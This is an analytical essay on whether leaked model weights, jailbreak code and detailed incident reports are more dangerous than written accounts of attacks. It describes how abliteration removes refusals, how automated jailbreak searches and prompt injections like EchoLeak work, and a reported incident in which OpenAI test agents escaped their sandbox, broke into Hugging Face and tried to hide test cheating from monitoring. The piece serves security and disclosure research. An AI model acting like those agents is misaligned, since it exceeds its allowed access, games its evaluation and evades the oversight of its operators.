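A stolen model is also likely to be more expensive to use than an open-weight one. Many companies lawfully run open-weight models for the public and spread the cost of the machines over thousands of users, but a legitimate company is unlikely to offer a stolen model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that one long attempt to break into a simulated company network cost $46 with GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The same attempt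 cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. For a criminal with little money, an open-weight model could be more useful than a somewhat better stolen one.

### Property by property

| | Leaked malware | Leaked weights |
|---|---|---|
| Skill needed to run it | Enough to compile the code and set up a server | Enough to install free software on a suitable machine, and more to turn the answers into an attack |
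| Hardware | One small server for Mirai | Anything from a laptop to 20 or more large processors |
| Recalling copies | Impossible after people have downloaded them | Equally impossible |
| Ending the danger with a patch | Fixing the flaw or changing the password stops that attack | No single fix exists; owners can only repair each weakness that someone finds with the model |
| Type of harm | Narrow: EternalBlue broke into unpatched Windows machines | Broad: the same file can produce exploits, fraudulent emails or ordinary software |
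| Descendants | Programmers add new targets and exploits | People retrain, merge and compress the model, or remove its refusals |
| Loss of value | As owners fix their machines | As developers release better models |

The biggest difference is the breadth of the harm. EternalBlue did one thing, and it worked for anyone who could follow the prompts. A stolen model can be used to attack many more things for the price of the electricity to run it, but someone has to choose a target, give the model a task and check its work. The model may also fail at the task, as Mythos Preview did with 13 of the 21 Windows flaws in Anthropic's tests.

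Model weights are also much harder than Mirai to rebuild from a written description. A competent programmer could have written a password guesser like Mirai's from MalwareMustDie's published analysis. Meta's paper on LLaMA described the design and the training data, but training the largest model took about a million processor-hours. In this respect, the claim that leaked artifacts are much more dangerous than written accounts is stronger for AI than for malware.

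Harm from leaked weights is harder to trace than harm from leaked malware, though. Researchers could count Mirai's botnets because infected devices scanned the internet in a recognisable way. A stolen model on a private machine produces no such signal, so outsiders see only the resulting attack and often can't tell which model helped with it. The lack of documented harm from leaked weights is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it would be for a botnet.

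### Removing the safeguards

An attacker can use leaked weights in two ways. The more obvious is to run them as a capable model that will do what its developer tried to prevent.

A company that sells access to a model protects it from misuse by training it to refuse certain requests, filtering requests and answers, watching for abuse and closing accounts. Only the results of the refusal training are in the weights, so anyone who steals them has only the model's refusals to get around.

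A model's refusals are now easy to remove. Removing safeguards used to take time and deep expertise, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). In 2024 the AI researcher Andrew Arditi and his colleagues discovered that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused a request. This led to *abliteration*, a technique that alters the weights to disable that part without retraining the whole model. By May 2026 Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024.

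Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that in July the site had more than 6,500 models labelled as abliterated, uncensored or "heretic", after a popular tool for removing a model's refusals. People often upload several compressed versions of one model, so the count is a better indication of how easy the method has become than of how many people use the results. Hugging Face forbids models designed to gain unauthorised access or write malicious code. In early October it took down a version of Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. The same creator still had other altered models on the site in November, and Hugging Face did not explain why it had removed only that one.

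Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that offering the finished models to everyone is a different matter. The same argument applies to malware, where others can use one person's work instead of repeating it. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the Heretic tool, answered that removing refusals only "turns a model into an answering machine". Stokel-Walker's article is itself a small attention hazard, because it names and links to several of the models.

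Weidmann is right that the technique gives a model no new knowledge. The harm it does depends on what the model could already do and how well its refusals worked. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* describes a pilot test for terrorist misuse that found almost no guardrails left on abliterated models. But the original safeguards may have been weak too. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that users of Russian-language hacking forums were already discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help them.

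In Anthropic's tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic has an interest in this result because it competes with Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3, and keeps its own weights secret. If the result holds, abliterating GLM-5.3 (editing its weights to remove refusals) makes a small difference, while a leak of Claude's weights would make a large one, because the safeguards that stopped these techniques would be gone.

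### How long the advantage lasts

A leaked model is only worth using while it is better than the models people can download legally. AISI estimated how far open models lag behind closed ones by comparing GLM-5.2 with older closed models on 70 short hacking tasks and on its simulated networks. CAISI, a US government testing centre, made a similar comparison with its own tests in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), as did Epoch AI in *Open-weight models*.

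| Estimate | Open-weight model | Months behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 |
| CAISI, hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| CAISI, overall ability | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| Epoch AI, hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, overall ability | Best models since January 2026 | 4 on average |

The estimates all put the lag at roughly four to seven months. They differ on whether it is longer for hacking or for general ability, probably because they use different tests.

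*GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests on known browser flaws, GLM-5.3 built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, so if thieves had stolen Mythos Preview when Anthropic announced it in April 2026, criminals would have had about the same ability at this task nearly five months earlier. Anthropic used those months to let selected defenders search for flaws with Mythos Preview, and Fasano and colleagues report that they found more than 10,000 in critical software. Criminals with the stolen model could have searched at the same time.

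A stolen copy of a newer model, such as Anthropic's Mythos 5, would have stayed ahead for longer, and by August it would still have been well ahead of anything free. Baptista and Chen reported Z.ai's own comparison of its GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5. The two were about level at finding and confirming flaws, but GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench against 78.0% for Mythos 5, and completed 130 tasks against 247 in a six-hour test of attack development.

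These estimates also assume that a leak would not change the lag. Other developers could study a leaked model, continue its training or train their own models on its answers. Open-weight models would then catch up with the stolen model sooner, and the leak would still have effects after they did.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back the model's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated it. Windows users had about twice as long between Microsoft's patch and the EternalBlue leak. Soon after the release, a start-up called Abliteration offered a version of GLM-5.3 without many of the usual safeguards and advertised it for "offensive cyber" work that other models refuse, according to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*.

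Yet the AI researcher Nathan Lambert found on October 6 that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after its release. Blanco reports that Lambert considers this a point against calls to ban open models. By contrast, a Mirai botnet disrupted Dyn three weeks after Mirai's code was released, and WannaCry struck four weeks after the EternalBlue leak. But attacks are hard to trace to a model, and criminals may need longer to build a business around a model than to run a finished tool.

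### A copy of the target

Attackers can also use leaked weights as a copy of the system they want to fool. Someone attacking a hosted model can only send it requests and read the answers, and the company may notice and close the account. With the weights, an attacker can make a million attempts in private and measure how each change in wording affects the model's internal calculations. An attack that works on the copy will probably work on the original, at least if the company relies on the model's own refusals. Researchers have even developed attacks on open models that also worked on closed ones.

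An attacker can use leaked weights to practise fooling a model that a company still runs, and leaked malware has no close equivalent to this use. The weights keep this value for as long as the company uses that model. The company can retire or retrain it, although an attack may survive some retraining. Progress in open-weight models does not reduce the value, because an attacker who wants to fool one company's model gains little from a better model made by someone else.

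The greater danger from a breach like the one at Fireworks may be that criminals could use a stolen model to learn how to fool the original. If a bank had trained a small model there to spot fraudulent payments, the criminals would learn little about hacking from it, and it might be less capable in general than a free model. But they could test invented payments on it until they found a kind that it approved, and then send those to the bank. An incomplete copy would be less reliable for this, because its answers might differ from those of the finished model.

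### Whether AI harms are harder to patch

Mirai and EternalBlue exploited weaknesses that owners could fix, though many didn't. Shevlane and Dafoe argued in 2020 that the social habits behind much AI misuse are, like physical locks, harder to change than software. In 2003, for example, a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system. Social remedies can also do harm, since people who learn to distrust faked text may stop believing true reports.

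Shevlane and Dafoe also doubted that detecting AI-generated content would solve the problem. The researchers who built Grover, a 2019 model that wrote fake news articles, used a detector to discard the fakes it could recognise. The detector then did worse on the rest unless it was trained on many of them. A detector for faked voices would have to monitor telephone calls, and it would sometimes flag real people. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security.

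Hacking is the misuse that now worries many people most, and it mainly works through software. Vendors can patch the flaws that defenders found with Mythos Preview just as they patch any others. Because individual flaws can be fixed this way, the 2020 argument seems to fit fraud and propaganda better than exploits. But while a patch makes an exploit useless against a patched machine, someone with a model can look for another flaw. Defenders would have to find and fix flaws faster than attackers find new ones, and the slow patching of BlueKeep is a reason to doubt that they all will.

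Others reply that defenders can use the models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July 2026 incident, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic named Papadatos called this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Delangue's argument is much weaker for stolen models than for open-weight ones. A hospital can lawfully install GLM-5.2, but running stolen weights would carry a legal risk that wouldn't deter criminals.

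The earliest test of these fears was GPT-2, a language model whose full weights OpenAI held back for most of 2019 because people might use it to mass-produce fake text. Two master's students trained and published their own version before OpenAI released the original. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The episode suggests that holding back weights can achieve little if other people will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe thought researchers should ignore that consideration and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Otherwise every developer could excuse a dangerous release by saying that another developer would soon do the same. How soon others will release an equivalent model matters more to a company deciding how much to spend on protecting its weights, because it can't control what other developers release.

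### Training methods as hazardous text

Leaked weights are far more useful to a criminal than any description of how a developer trained them, though the description may be just as useful to another AI developer. By June 2023, researchers at Berkeley had used Meta's published account of LLaMA and donated computing to train their own versions of its smaller models, without needing the leaked files.

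GLM-5.3 is a more recent example. Z.ai built it on the same underlying model as GLM-5.2 and credited all the improvement to *post-training*, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Post-training is the stage in which a developer teaches particular skills to a model that has already learned from a huge body of text. GLM-5.2 had been available for anyone to download since June, so until Z.ai released the new weights in August, a rival lacked only the method and the data and computing to apply it.

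Suppose training a model costs $200 million, and someone leaks a written method that cuts the cost to $100 million. A developer that can afford the lower cost saves $100 million and can use the method on its next model too. A criminal with $10,000 gains nothing. If the weights leak instead, the criminal can use a $200 million model for the price of renting processors, but the model won't improve unless somebody trains it further. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, rival developers are in the Goldilocks zone for the method, and criminals are in it for the weights.

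Anthropic guards its model weights closely, and it has also treated written evidence about its research as hazardous. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November by the independent evaluator METR, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR had seen internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. Outsiders can't tell how much of that evidence described training methods, or how far the redactions protected the public rather than Anthropic's business.

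A model's output can also help a rival developer. In *distillation*, a developer trains one model on another's answers, and the text a model produces while working through a problem is especially useful for this. OpenAI normally hides that text. In *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, Townsend (2026) reported that the security company Xint had found a flaw in how OpenAI's system condenses long conversations. Xint's researchers used the flaw to move the hidden reasoning from one model to another, which could make distillation cheaper. This text gives a rival part of the benefit of having the weights, although the rival still has to pay for training.

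A US Commerce Department rule of January 2025 required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, defined as those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. It put no similar control on written training methods. The rule exempted published weights and the weights of closed models less capable than the best open ones, so more closed models would have become exempt as open models improved. The department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it.

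## Attack code and prompts aimed at AI systems

A written description of an attack on a language model is often hard to distinguish from the attack itself, because copying a paragraph from a report into a chatbot may be all it takes to carry out the attack. The distinction is clearer in other cases. The US export rule could treat model weights and written training methods differently because a file of numbers is easy to tell from a document. Mirai's source code is just as easy to tell from MalwareMustDie's description of it.

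### Why a paragraph can be an attack

A description of the Mirai malware cannot harm a security camera until somebody writes a program based on it, because cameras respond to logins and commands. A language model takes ordinary sentences as input and acts on them, so an attack written in sentences can be used as written. A few older attacks also need only text, such as a line typed into a website form, but that text usually looks like computer code.

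In a jailbreak, the user writes the misleading text. Developers train a model to refuse using examples of requests it should turn down. The examples can't cover every wording, so an unusual request may get an answer where a plain one would not.

In a prompt injection, the attack text comes from a third party, such as the sender of an email that an AI assistant is summarising. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) explains why the assistant may obey it. The software joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the email into one sequence before the model reads them. Only special markers show where each part begins, and the model processes all the parts in the same way. It has learned to follow instructions, and nothing in its design prevents it from following the ones in the email.

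Programmers can protect a database by checking that what people type into a form has the expected structure. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) points out that this doesn't work for prompt injection, because ordinary language has no fixed structure to check.

### Code that searches for jailbreaks

In July 2023, Zou, Wang and colleagues released a program that finds jailbreaks automatically, described in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. It adds a string of text to a forbidden request and changes the string little by little, keeping changes that make the model more likely to comply. The search requires access to a model's weights, so they ran it on Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of small open-weight models. They looked for strings that worked with many requests and on several models at once, then tried them on closed models with 388 new requests.

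| Closed model | Success with the request alone | Success with the best of several strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 46.9% |
| PaLM-2 | 0% | 66.0% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 2.1% |

The last column uses a lenient standard, since an attack counted as a success if any of the strings worked. For PaLM-2, one harmful answer out of eight was also enough to count as a success.

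Zou and colleagues published their code but left out the complete strings, which is like publishing a program that writes viruses but withholding the viruses. This makes some sense, because anyone can paste a string into a chatbot, whereas running the code takes skill and a suitable processor. But if a company blocks a known string, the code can produce another. Zou and colleagues had warned OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, and expected their examples to stop working. They defended the release by arguing that the method was simple and that any dedicated team would have discovered it. They also thought the added harm was small "for the time being", because people were already sharing handwritten jailbreaks.

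There is little sign that criminals adopted the code as they had Mirai's. Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, studied jailbreaks from 2023 and excluded automated ones, which they considered less common, costly to use and reliant on expertise. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, cite research in which attackers overwhelmingly preferred cheaper methods, such as phishing and stolen passwords, to attacks optimised against a particular model.

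The strings also transfer poorly to recent closed models. Hofer and colleagues ran a similar search, but for prompt injection, on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. They then took tasks on which the search had succeeded and tried the same strings on other models. Success fell below 2% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but strings designed to work across many tasks succeeded 7.7% of the time on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some newer models resist even a search run directly on their own weights. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), whose title refers to the 2023 method, reports success rates of 62.6% for a Qwen model but only 4.0% for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B.

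Subtracting the new percentages from the old ones would be a mistake, because these percentages depend heavily on who or what judges the answers. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) scored one type of attack in two ways. It succeeded 96.0% of the time when a program looked only for words associated with refusal, and 2.7% of the time when a language model judged whether the answers were harmful.

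*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 published attack methods more fairly by running them on 12 Llama and GPT models and applying the same strict judge to all the results. An answer counted as a success only if it fully addressed the original question. Success rates were generally lower on newer models. Several methods did much worse than originally reported because they reworded the question so heavily that the model answered a different one.

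Attack strings transfer best between related models. Hofer and colleagues' attacks worked 25% to 36% of the time on Qwen3-32B, a larger relative of the model they had used to find them. Zou and colleagues suspected that their strings did well on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna was trained on GPT-3.5's answers. An attacker with a stolen copy of the target's weights could search for strings on the target itself and wouldn't need them to transfer.

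### What happens to a published prompt

In 2023 anyone could copy a jailbreak from JailbreakChat, a website where people uploaded prompts and voted for the ones that worked. These prompts were *universal*, meaning that users could reuse them by inserting a different question. Davies compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe in *State of Jailbreaks*. His team tests safeguards with leading AI companies and has found a universal jailbreak for every frontier model it tested, though finding one now takes far more effort.

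Nobody seems to have tracked a single prompt from before its publication until after the developer's response. The nearest substitute is to try old prompts on successive models. 0DIN, a security company with a commercial interest in the subject, did this with its own collection. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 130 jailbreaks worked on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. The last figure is a minimum because 0DIN lost access to Fable 5 before it finished testing. All 11 were known before Fable 5 came out, so a few old prompts still worked on the new model.

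*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that fixed templates worked even less often. About 50,000 such attempts on each model produced 80 harmful answers from Opus 4.8 (0.17%) and 17 from Fable 5 (0.04%). Attacks that revised the prompt after each failure succeeded 8.52% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 5.02% against Fable 5. Newer models aren't always safer. The two kinds of attack that the study tried on all three models succeeded 8.19% of the time against the later Fable 5.1, compared with 2.72% against Fable 5.

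Old attack prompts still work on less protected systems. *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (2025) tested prompt injections on a range of models. The 20 most effective templates of a larger set, several of which had been public since at least 2023, succeeded in 5% to 15% of runs, so a typical old template would do worse.

A prompt that works on one model may not work on another. According to *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), only 151 of 3,212 prompts, or 4.7%, worked at least nine times in ten on every model tested. Another 6.7% almost never worked on any of them, and the remaining 89% fell in between.

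In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which is the best-documented response to a specific jailbreak. Tom's Hardware reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Anthropic had refused to fix a jailbreak of Fable 5. Anthropic called the jailbreak "narrow, non-universal" and said that other models, including GPT-5.5, could do the same work. The security expert Katie Moussouris, who had read the government's report, told *The Atlantic* that Fable 5 had refused one plain request about insecure code but complied with another worded differently. She considered this "the model working as intended" for defenders (quoted in Willison, 2026).

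By July 1 the models were back, and a new filter on Fable 5 blocked the technique "in over 99% of cases", according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. The press had described the wording in the meantime, but readers could not try it on Fable 5 before the filter was ready because Anthropic had cut off all users, which the makers of the cameras that Mirai infected had no way to do.

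A filter that stops 99% of attempts can still fail against a persistent attacker. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar effect without using a jailbreak. They put each harmful request to an open-weight model 100 times, and by the stricter scoring method, half of the requests got a harmful answer at least once. On a hosted service, however, the company can notice the failed attempts and close the account.

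### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a prompt injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and files. An attacker outside the company could email an employee instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it could read the email and pass confidential information to the attacker, even if the employee never clicked on anything. A report in the AI Incident Database lists the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10.

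The Aim Security researchers who discovered the flaw built a working attack and told Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed its servers in May. On June 11 it published an advisory numbered CVE-2025-32711, and Aim released its technical account the same day, as SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* reported. The account described how the attack got past each of Copilot's defences. Publishing it in February would have endangered every company that used Copilot, but by June the attack no longer worked.

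Customers had nothing to install for EchoLeak because Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers. By contrast, descriptions of BlueKeep stayed dangerous for months because many computer owners were slow to install the patch. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited EchoLeak. It was well placed to check because it ran the service, though it also had an interest in reassuring customers.

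The fix did not remove the underlying weakness, which is that models read instructions and untrusted text together. Willison (2025) described EchoLeak as an extension of an attack already seen in a dozen products. Pustozerova and colleagues list other flaws in Microsoft's Copilot Studio and in GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. Aim's account may have helped people look for similar flaws, but it isn't known whether it led anyone to these particular flaws.

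Jailbreaks are less likely to be reported privately and fixed before they are published. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no channel for reporting flaws and only 18% mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Of the policies that addressed prompt injection, 71% accepted reports of it, compared with 27% of those that addressed jailbreaking. A researcher whose report nobody will accept has less reason to wait for a fix before publishing.

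### Quotations inside incident reports

Suppose a city library has an AI assistant that reads the public's book reviews and recommends books. Someone submits a review containing instructions for the assistant, and for two days the assistant recommends a book about growing turnips to every visitor. The library could describe this incident at three levels of detail.

| What the library publishes | What an attacker gains | What a defender gains |
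|---|---|---|
| "A prompt injection in a review changed the assistant's recommendations." | The knowledge that reviews can mislead this assistant | A reason to check any assistant that reads text from strangers |
| The same, plus "The review posed as a notice from our staff, and our filter skipped long reviews." | An approach to try and a gap to aim for, but the attacker must still write the review and test it | Two specific weaknesses to look for and fix |
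| The same, plus the full text of the review | An attack that may work on any similar assistant once the attacker changes the book's title | An exact test of the fix, and wording to search for in old reviews |

The third version contains an attack artifact, though it looks like a more thorough incident account. How dangerous that is depends on who else is exposed. If 300 libraries use the same assistant and its maker runs it for all of them, one fix protects them all, as it did with EchoLeak. If each library runs its own copy, the other 299 may still be vulnerable when the report comes out. The library could publish the second version and send the full text privately to the maker and the other libraries.

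Usable attack prompts are most likely to slip into reports through transcripts. Pustozerova and colleagues, drawing on 23 experts, want investigators to have the complete messages between user and agent, the agent's reasoning and the outside data it read. They have good reason, since malicious instructions may exist only briefly in the material an agent is working on. But they distinguish between what a company records and what it discloses, and they leave open how much detail a public report should contain. They suggest that standard reports use fixed categories instead of narrative text to protect privacy, which would also keep out usable attack prompts.

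Removing the attacker's words from a transcript may not make it safe to share, because the transcript also contains any exploit the agent wrote during the incident. Some transcripts contain no attack, because the model misbehaved after an ordinary request. Those are closer to incident accounts, although they may show what circumstances set off the behaviour.

Keeping prompts private hinders defenders. Piet and colleagues trained a jailbreak detector on examples from the first month of their data, most of which came from public collections. When they left the detector unchanged, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. With the detector set to raise very few false alarms, retraining it every week cut the overall share missed from 4% to 0.3%. The retraining used the detector's own classifications of new prompts, so a large company could do it with its own traffic.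 A small company that sees few attacks has more to gain from other people's examples.

Maple and colleagues handled their benchmark somewhat like the library's second version, withholding the prompts but reporting that role-play, templates and structured formats were among the most effective approaches. Under attack, models gave unsafe answers between 14.78% and 22.66% of the time, depending on the subject. These findings can help attackers choose where to start, as well as help developers see which defences need work.

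### When the name of a technique is enough

A critic could object that the library's first version is also dangerous. If a capable model can write the malicious review itself, an attacker may need only the words "prompt injection in a review".

Another experiment by Hofer and colleagues comes close to testing this. They gave one model a goal and a list of general strategies, and had it write prompt injections and revise them based on the target's responses. With GPT-5 as the attacker, injections meant to work across many tasks succeeded 45.2% of the time on Qwen3-4B and 4.7% on GPT-5 itself. With the weaker GPT-5-mini, the figures were 10.7% and 0.4%. A better attacking model therefore made up for a lot of missing detail, at least in the kinds of task it had practised. On travel bookings, which it had not practised, its success rate against GPT-5 fell to zero.

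The attacking model had the list of strategies in every run, so the experiment can't show how much the names helped. The attackers' safety training also interfered with the attacks. GPT-5-mini sometimes refused to write an attack, and sometimes wrote text warning the target that the message was a malicious prompt injection.

The red-team study of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 suggests that feedback from failed attempts helps attackers more than any published text. On Opus 4.8, attacks revised after each failure succeeded about 50 times as often as fixed templates. If attacks on well-protected models succeed mostly through this kind of persistence, naming a technique or quoting an old prompt in full adds little danger. On weaker systems, quoting the prompt is still riskier than naming the technique, because someone with no skill can paste in a template from 2023 and sometimes succeed.

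Accounts like Aim's put several tricks together in an order that worked, which saves an attacker the effort of combining them, even when each trick is familiar. The usual reply to critics of publication, that the techniques are public anyway, is therefore weaker for these accounts than for ones that only name a technique. An attacker who reads that an incident involved prompt injection has probably learned nothing new.

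The reply fails when the technique is so simple that a reader could reproduce it from a description. The Fable 5 bypass was a slight change of wording, so a newspaper could hardly explain it without printing something close to the prompt. Readers of Kaminsky's leaked DNS method, by contrast, still had to write a program to use it. Before publishing an incident account, a developer could test for this by giving one capable model the draft and another only the name of the technique. The developer would then compare how often each model breaks an unfixed copy of the system.

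## What followed from published accounts of AI incidents

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Within six weeks, the two companies and an outside team had published several accounts, some of them long and technical. In mid-August, before the longest account came out, attackers began breaking into servers that ran JFrog Artifactory, the program through which the models had reached the internet. Patches and exploit code explain most of this activity at least as well as the published accounts do, although the attacks resemble the harm that critics of publication fear.

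### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, with the usual safeguards off, to measure how well its models could hack. It ran tens of thousands of agents in an environment that was supposed to keep them apart and off the internet. Some of the tasks were probably impossible to solve as intended. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Most ran an unreleased research model, and about 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol. Between July 11 and 13, the agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems and copied some private code and data. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI found evidence on July 20 that its agents were responsible and said so publicly the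 next day.

### What each account contained

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the notice of July 16, was short and contained no code. It named the part of the service where the attack began and the general types of flaw involved, said those flaws were now closed, and advised users to replace their access tokens.

Hugging Face published a much fuller timeline in late July, which ran to 23 pages when a reporter for Fortune (2026) printed it. This one quoted the attackers' code. In the excerpts that Willison (2026) reproduced, placeholders replace the payload and a network address, so a reader can see how a trick worked but not everything it delivered. By then, the flaws that first let the agents in could no longer be exploited at Hugging Face, although other companies may have made similar mistakes.

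OpenAI's 37-page report came out on August 26, after a short announcement, an update of seven bullet points and a talk at the Black Hat security conference. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, judged it notably less technical than Hugging Face's timeline because it was almost all text and had no code snippets. The text still names many of the software features that the agents abused and the kinds of flaw they used, and a table at the end gives the time of each main event to the minute. Someone who knows the software could learn a lot from this. Models now work so well from written descriptions that leaving out the code is a weaker precaution than it would have been in 2020.

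The outside review came out the same day. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 of the messages and files the agents had exchanged. Many transcripts were too long for a person to read, so the reviewers had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. They acknowledged that it made mistakes. The model had also taken part in the attack, and they couldn't rule out that it was deliberately deceiving them.

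| Account | Kinds of detail | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 16 | Where the attack began, what it reached, and advice to users | Code, and the attacker's identity, which Hugging Face didn't yet know |
| Hugging Face, late July | A detailed timeline with excerpts of the attackers' code | At least some payloads and addresses |
| OpenAI, August 26 | Techniques in prose, exact times, OpenAI's own failures and its planned fixes | Code, the agents' instructions and their actual messages |
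| METR, August 26 | The agents' messages and reasoning, and how they divided the work | Full transcripts, most of the raw reasoning, and details of the research model |

METR's review changed the explanation of why the agents attacked. OpenAI wrote that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR found that they had already worked out how to produce the correct answers, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored so they could hide the cheating. They were worried about an automated check of their transcripts that OpenAI wasn't using. Developers need to know this to prevent a repeat, but it is of almost no use to an intruder. The evidence about motive came from the transcripts, and the reviewers could publish their findings without releasing them.

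### What stayed private, and who asked for more

People began asking OpenAI for details within days of its announcement. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now runs a policy research centre at Georgetown University. She wanted "far more details" so that others could learn from the incident, and more openness about how AI companies use their models internally. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who has left the company, asked for a detailed transcript and wanted to know whether the agent in charge knew about the hacking and how it justified what it did. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research posted 13 questions and later became one of the three outside reviewers.

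Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for "radical transparency". According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026), he asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack for others to study and to provide $100 million worth of computing for cyber defence.

Most of these requests had little to do with working exploits. Toner and Schulman asked about decisions, oversight and the agents' reasoning, and the August reports answered some of their questions in prose. A full transcript would have answered more of them, but it would also have contained any attack code the agents wrote. Delangue's request may have covered that code too. A company can satisfy most people who want to understand such an incident without giving them the means to repeat it.

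OpenAI withheld some information for reasons other than concern about misuse. It had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's outside review. METR's private report contained over 100 excerpts of raw reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30 to protect its intellectual property, and METR paraphrased some of the rest. OpenAI also removed some figures and an explanation of how it had trained and used the research model. METR said that, except where its report noted otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions was missing. It also admitted that it depends on good relations with AI companies and had worried about discouraging them from inviting outsiders again.

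Forlini also noted that the exact instructions OpenAI gave the agents are not public. ExploitGym comes with standard instructions, but a company can change them, so outsiders can only guess which instructions OpenAI used.

OpenAI published a 37-page account of what the research model did, but it stopped using the model, encrypted the weights and moved them to restricted storage. Anyone who stole the weights could use them to attack new targets, whereas the account describes attacks on particular systems, many of which their owners had repaired by the time it was published. The main exception was Artifactory, because thousands of organisations may run their own copies and JFrog can't repair those for them.

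### The flaws in Artifactory

Artifactory stores the packages of code that a company's programmers and automated systems download when they build software. Whoever controls a company's copy may be able to insert malicious code into everything the company builds. JFrog hosts and updates Artifactory in the cloud for some customers. Others, including OpenAI, run it on their own machines and have to install updates themselves.

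JFrog released fixes for a group of flaws on July 27. Its public statement, *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026), focused on how quickly the two companies had worked together and gave few specifics. The release notes listed CVE numbers with no mention that anyone had exploited the flaws, and JFrog declined to tell a reporter what an attacker would need to exploit them. The reporter pointed out that customers rely on such details to judge their risk.

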